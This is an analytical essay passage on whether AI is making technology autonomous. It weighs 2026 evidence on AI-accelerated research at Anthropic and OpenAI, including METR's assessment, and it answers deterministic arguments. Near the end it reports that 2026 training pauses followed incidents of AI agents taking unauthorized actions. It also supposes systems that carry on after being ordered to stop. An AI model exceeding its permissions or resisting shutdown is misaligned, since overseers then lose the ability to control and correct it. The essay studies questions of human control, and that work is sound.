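A claim that AI makes technology autonomous could be about who does the research, who sets its aims or who can stop it. Suppose a drug company fully automates its laboratory, so that machines propose the molecules, run the tests and write up the results. The directors still choose which diseases to work on, and a regulator can still shut the laboratory down. A sociologist asking why the laboratory studied baldness and not malaria would still look at investors, patients and patent law.

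The social-shaping objection to Bostrom therefore still holds when research is automated. It would be weaker if the machines chose the diseases for their own reasons, or if nobody could close the laboratory, because interests and institutions would then no longer explain much of what the laboratory produced.

Doing the work and choosing the aims can overlap. Winner quotes Aristotle's remark that masters would not need slaves if each tool could do its own work, at a word of command or "by intelligent anticipation". A loom that obeys commands replaces the weaver's labour, while one that anticipates what its owner wants also makes some of the owner's choices. The owner may not notice those choices until the loom makes a wrong one.

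In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, described three possible futures that differ in much the same way. As The Decoder reported, progress might stall, AI might do far more of the work while people keep control of its direction, or AI systems might improve themselves in a full loop. Anthropic placed itself on the second path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. That would greatly change who does research, but it would not by itself make technology autonomous, because people would still direct the work.

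### How much of the research AI does

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are already integral to research at leading AI companies, and some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Later evidence shows AI doing much more of the work, but each measurement is narrowly defined.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). That figure was for August, and Anthropic's figure for February was under 1 per cent. "Leads" includes work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share is also a poor guide to speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would still take 74 per cent of the time, a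 speed-up of about 1.35 times.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

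Well-defined tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more of it by giving AI agents the research questions behind unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering in two case studies, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using a different company's model, had a similar result. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents fell short in judgement rather than programming, which suggests that the later stages of automation may be harder than the earlier ones.

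Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. They would be strong enough if each unit of progress led to more than one further unit, because progress would then keep growing without people. Suppose instead that each unit helps researchers make only another half unit, which helps them make another quarter, and so on. The total would be two units, so feedback would double the progress, but progress would die out unless people kept supplying the first unit. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal before research can run without people.

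### An outside look at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence appeared two months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

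The estimate depends heavily on the comparison, as the figures in Bot Mutiny show.

| What METR compared | Speed-up over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

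METR gives two possible reasons for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look greater than it is, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index also favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. But it could understate future improvement if AI takes over more of the research.

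METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but is very unsure of that figure. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls, saying that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and in May 2026 it had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing (METR, 2026). Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving only about twice as fast. This would happen if AI made about 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster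 and did not speed up the rest.

The assessment has a serious weakness, which METR states at the beginning. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. That difficulty is close to the first of Winner's doubts, since the people who made the system can't measure precisely how it affects their own work.

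Readers therefore have to take more on trust from METR than they would from an open study. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and an outsider with access to unpublished data is a better source than a company reporting on itself. The estimate of a doubled pace is the best available for one company, but it would be a mistake to apply it to science in general.

### What people still decide

METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express reports that people remain in control of the process, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". McCandlish says AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

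Anthropic's internal figures give some idea of what this control looks like. In March 2026, AI agents worked more hours than people for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Yet the agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, answer a question or approve something. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

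The waiting shows that people still make many of the decisions, but it also gives the company a reason to let them make fewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same problem in programming at Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company under pressure could remove the delay by letting AI approve more of the work. Each step might be sensible, but after enough of them nobody might be able to take the work back. Winner's "technological drift" describes this process better than any story in which a machine seizes control.

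There is less evidence about who sets the aims, and most of it comes from the companies. OpenAI's statement that people set its priorities is plausible, but leaves out how they choose them. If AI is much better at problems whose answers are easy to check, researchers may gradually favour those problems over others that matter more. That would be reverse adaptation, and it could happen even if people approved every project.

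Data on scientists could show whether reverse adaptation is happening. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, partly to learn why scientists use Claude more for some research tasks than others. To show reverse adaptation, the evidence would have to show that scientists were changing the questions they asked. Heavy use for one kind of task would not be enough, since they may only be saving time there.

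### Whether the future is already written

Some people in the AI industry think none of these choices matters much. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

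Their argument runs as follows:

1. Technologies depend on earlier ones, and people discover this order and do not design it.
2. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's filed papers for a very similar device. More recently, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
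3. Societies that had no contact with one another have arrived at similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.
4. People can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one with unique and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons.
5. AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that only assists them, so somebody will build it.

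This is a much harder determinism than Bostrom's. Barnett and colleagues expect roughly the same technologies to appear in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They also expect certain social structures to emerge at each stage of development, so they come close to saying that technology and incentives fix society's future too, which Bostrom denies.

Barnett and colleagues' historical evidence is selective. The two-year wait for GPT-4 looks less typical beside the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for thousands of years. Their list of convergent inventions includes the wheel, but nobody in the Americas used wheeled carts before Europeans came. They answer the case of human cloning by saying that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. This is reasonable, but it narrows their claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming rewards, whereas the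 essay begins with a claim about technology in general.

Barnett and colleagues also say that people can choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about, which would give people some control over timing. They treat this as a small concession because they think automation will come either way. But with a black ball, control over timing could matter a lot, since a delay might last until a defence was ready.

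Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can slow some technologies and speed up others, and accuses Mechanize of making a philosophy out of joining a process it says nobody can stop. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the argument leaves out agency entirely. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. In Bostrom's terms, such a civilization would have partly left the semi-anarchic default condition.

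The belief that nobody can stop developing AI may also help make itself true. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to. Suppose that ten AI laboratories would each pause if they expected at least seven of the others to pause. All ten pause if they all expect a general pause, but none does if they all expect a race, even though the technology and incentives are the same. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* found that claims of inevitable progress are common in the public writing of AI executives, although the executives it studied held a wide range of views. Such claims could affect whether laboratories pause or race.

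The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet and explicitly reject technological determinism. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting organizations to adopt them are different processes, and adoption is slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to adopt AI about as slowly, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

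The argument that organizations adopt AI slowly is persuasive about hospitals, banks and government offices, where rules and habits delay every new system. It applies less well to an AI laboratory, whose researchers can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. It also gives limited reassurance about a Type-1 vulnerability, because slow adoption by most organizations doesn't protect civilization from a technology that only one small group needs to adopt.

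In *Why do we need social singularity?*, which focuses on how society might push back, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. One model of self-improving AI, for example, assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. In reality, people interpret a new technology, organize for or against it, and lock in some designs by accident. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Kulveit, who has himself objected to determinism, faces the same charge here because he co-wrote one of the scenarios Jedlička criticizes.

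Jedlička makes a good case that a forecast should include opposition. But a list of social mechanisms doesn't show how strong they would be, or that they would make the world safer. He himself imagines a bloc of workers, companies and investors who depend on AI and would make its expansion harder to stop by defending it. Winner later made a related complaint about scholars of social construction. According to Technology and Society, he thought their methods useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for illuminating present ones.

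### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a public release planned for October. Much of this followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorized actions.

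The pauses count against the idea that AI development is already beyond human control. Companies with strong commercial reasons to continue noticed a problem, stopped part of their work and decided when to start again. But the incidents also show that people with the authority to stop a system can still learn too late what it is doing.

Others asked for the whole industry to slow down. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the most advanced work. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for a slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call. Mechanize's stream metaphor leaves out this kind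 of political response.

So far, though, the pauses have been short compared with the acceleration. A laboratory that worked at twice its old pace and paused for two weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 1.9 years. It would have to pause for 26 weeks to return to its old annual rate. Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, around the time that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

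*Reframing Technocracy*, from The Frailest Thing, describes Winner as wanting to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?" He meant that some conditions might control a technological society no matter who held power in it. Anthropic is an uncomfortable example, because its head wants the industry to slow down while his company speeds up. The example isn't conclusive, because most of the acceleration that METR measured came before his essay, and he was asking for coordination, which one company can't supply. But if his rivals agreed with him and they all still sped up, the best explanation would be Dafoe's, that competition forces reluctant actors forward.

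Governments could change that by holding every company to the same limits, but the American government has chosen not to. President Trump disagreed with the call for a slowdown, as did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat. This refusal is a political decision that a different president could reverse, so it supports the social-shaping view of why AI is developing so fast. For now, though, the government is unlikely to use its power to stop the whole American industry.

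People also need to know when to use a brake. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and its reviewers can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, a promise to respond when it is crossed offers less protection than it appears to.

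Warnings can even speed up the danger they describe. Technology and Society gives the example of the letter that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The letter asked for watchfulness and more research, and it helped start the American bomb programme. A government that reads about research speed doubling might regulate its laboratories or decide that it has to keep up.

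### Speed, direction and the ability to stop

**Speed.** AI is probably making AI research considerably faster, at least at Anthropic. The evidence doesn't show an equal effect on biology or physics, where experiments take time no matter who plans them, and in the trial with 153 novices, the models of mid-2025 gave no clear benefit in core laboratory work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong, and that the laboratories could stop or others could stop them. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

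Faster research would leave institutions less time to prepare. In the earlier example of institutions that take 20 years to build, halving the warning from 5 years to 2.5 lowers the chance of survival from 47 to about 42 per cent. AI might also speed up vaccines and other defences, so protective technologies could still arrive first. Legislators and diplomats would have to work faster in either case.

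Faster research is not evidence that the urn contains a black ball, but it makes people somewhat more likely to find a rare one within a given time, if there is one. In a blind search through recipes with ten choices at every step, doubling the speed lets people cover recipes only about a third of a step longer in the same time, and a thousandfold increase adds three steps. AI would make a bigger difference if it became good at judging where to look.

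As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, people still set the aims of AI research. A small number of executives, researchers and investors make these decisions, and governments influence them. Melman's advice to identify the decision-makers applies very well here. Automation has therefore not weakened the claim that interests and institutions influence which technologies appear. Reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to suit the available means, could weaken it gradually, and a company might not notice.

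If AI systems began to set their own aims, Bostrom's definitions would need revision. His default condition requires a recognizably human range of motives, which a world where machines directed research might no longer have. By the letter of the definition, that world could have left the default condition without becoming any safer. The word "sufficiently" in his hypothesis would have to be defined to exclude such an exit.

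**The ability to stop.** A single company can stop its own work, and two companies partly did so in 2026. Nobody has shown that the whole industry can stop, or that one company can stop for long while its rivals continue. So far the obstacle has been rivalry between people, not resistance from machines, so a treaty or a law could in principle remove it. The machines would become an obstacle if a company ordered its systems to stop and they carried on.
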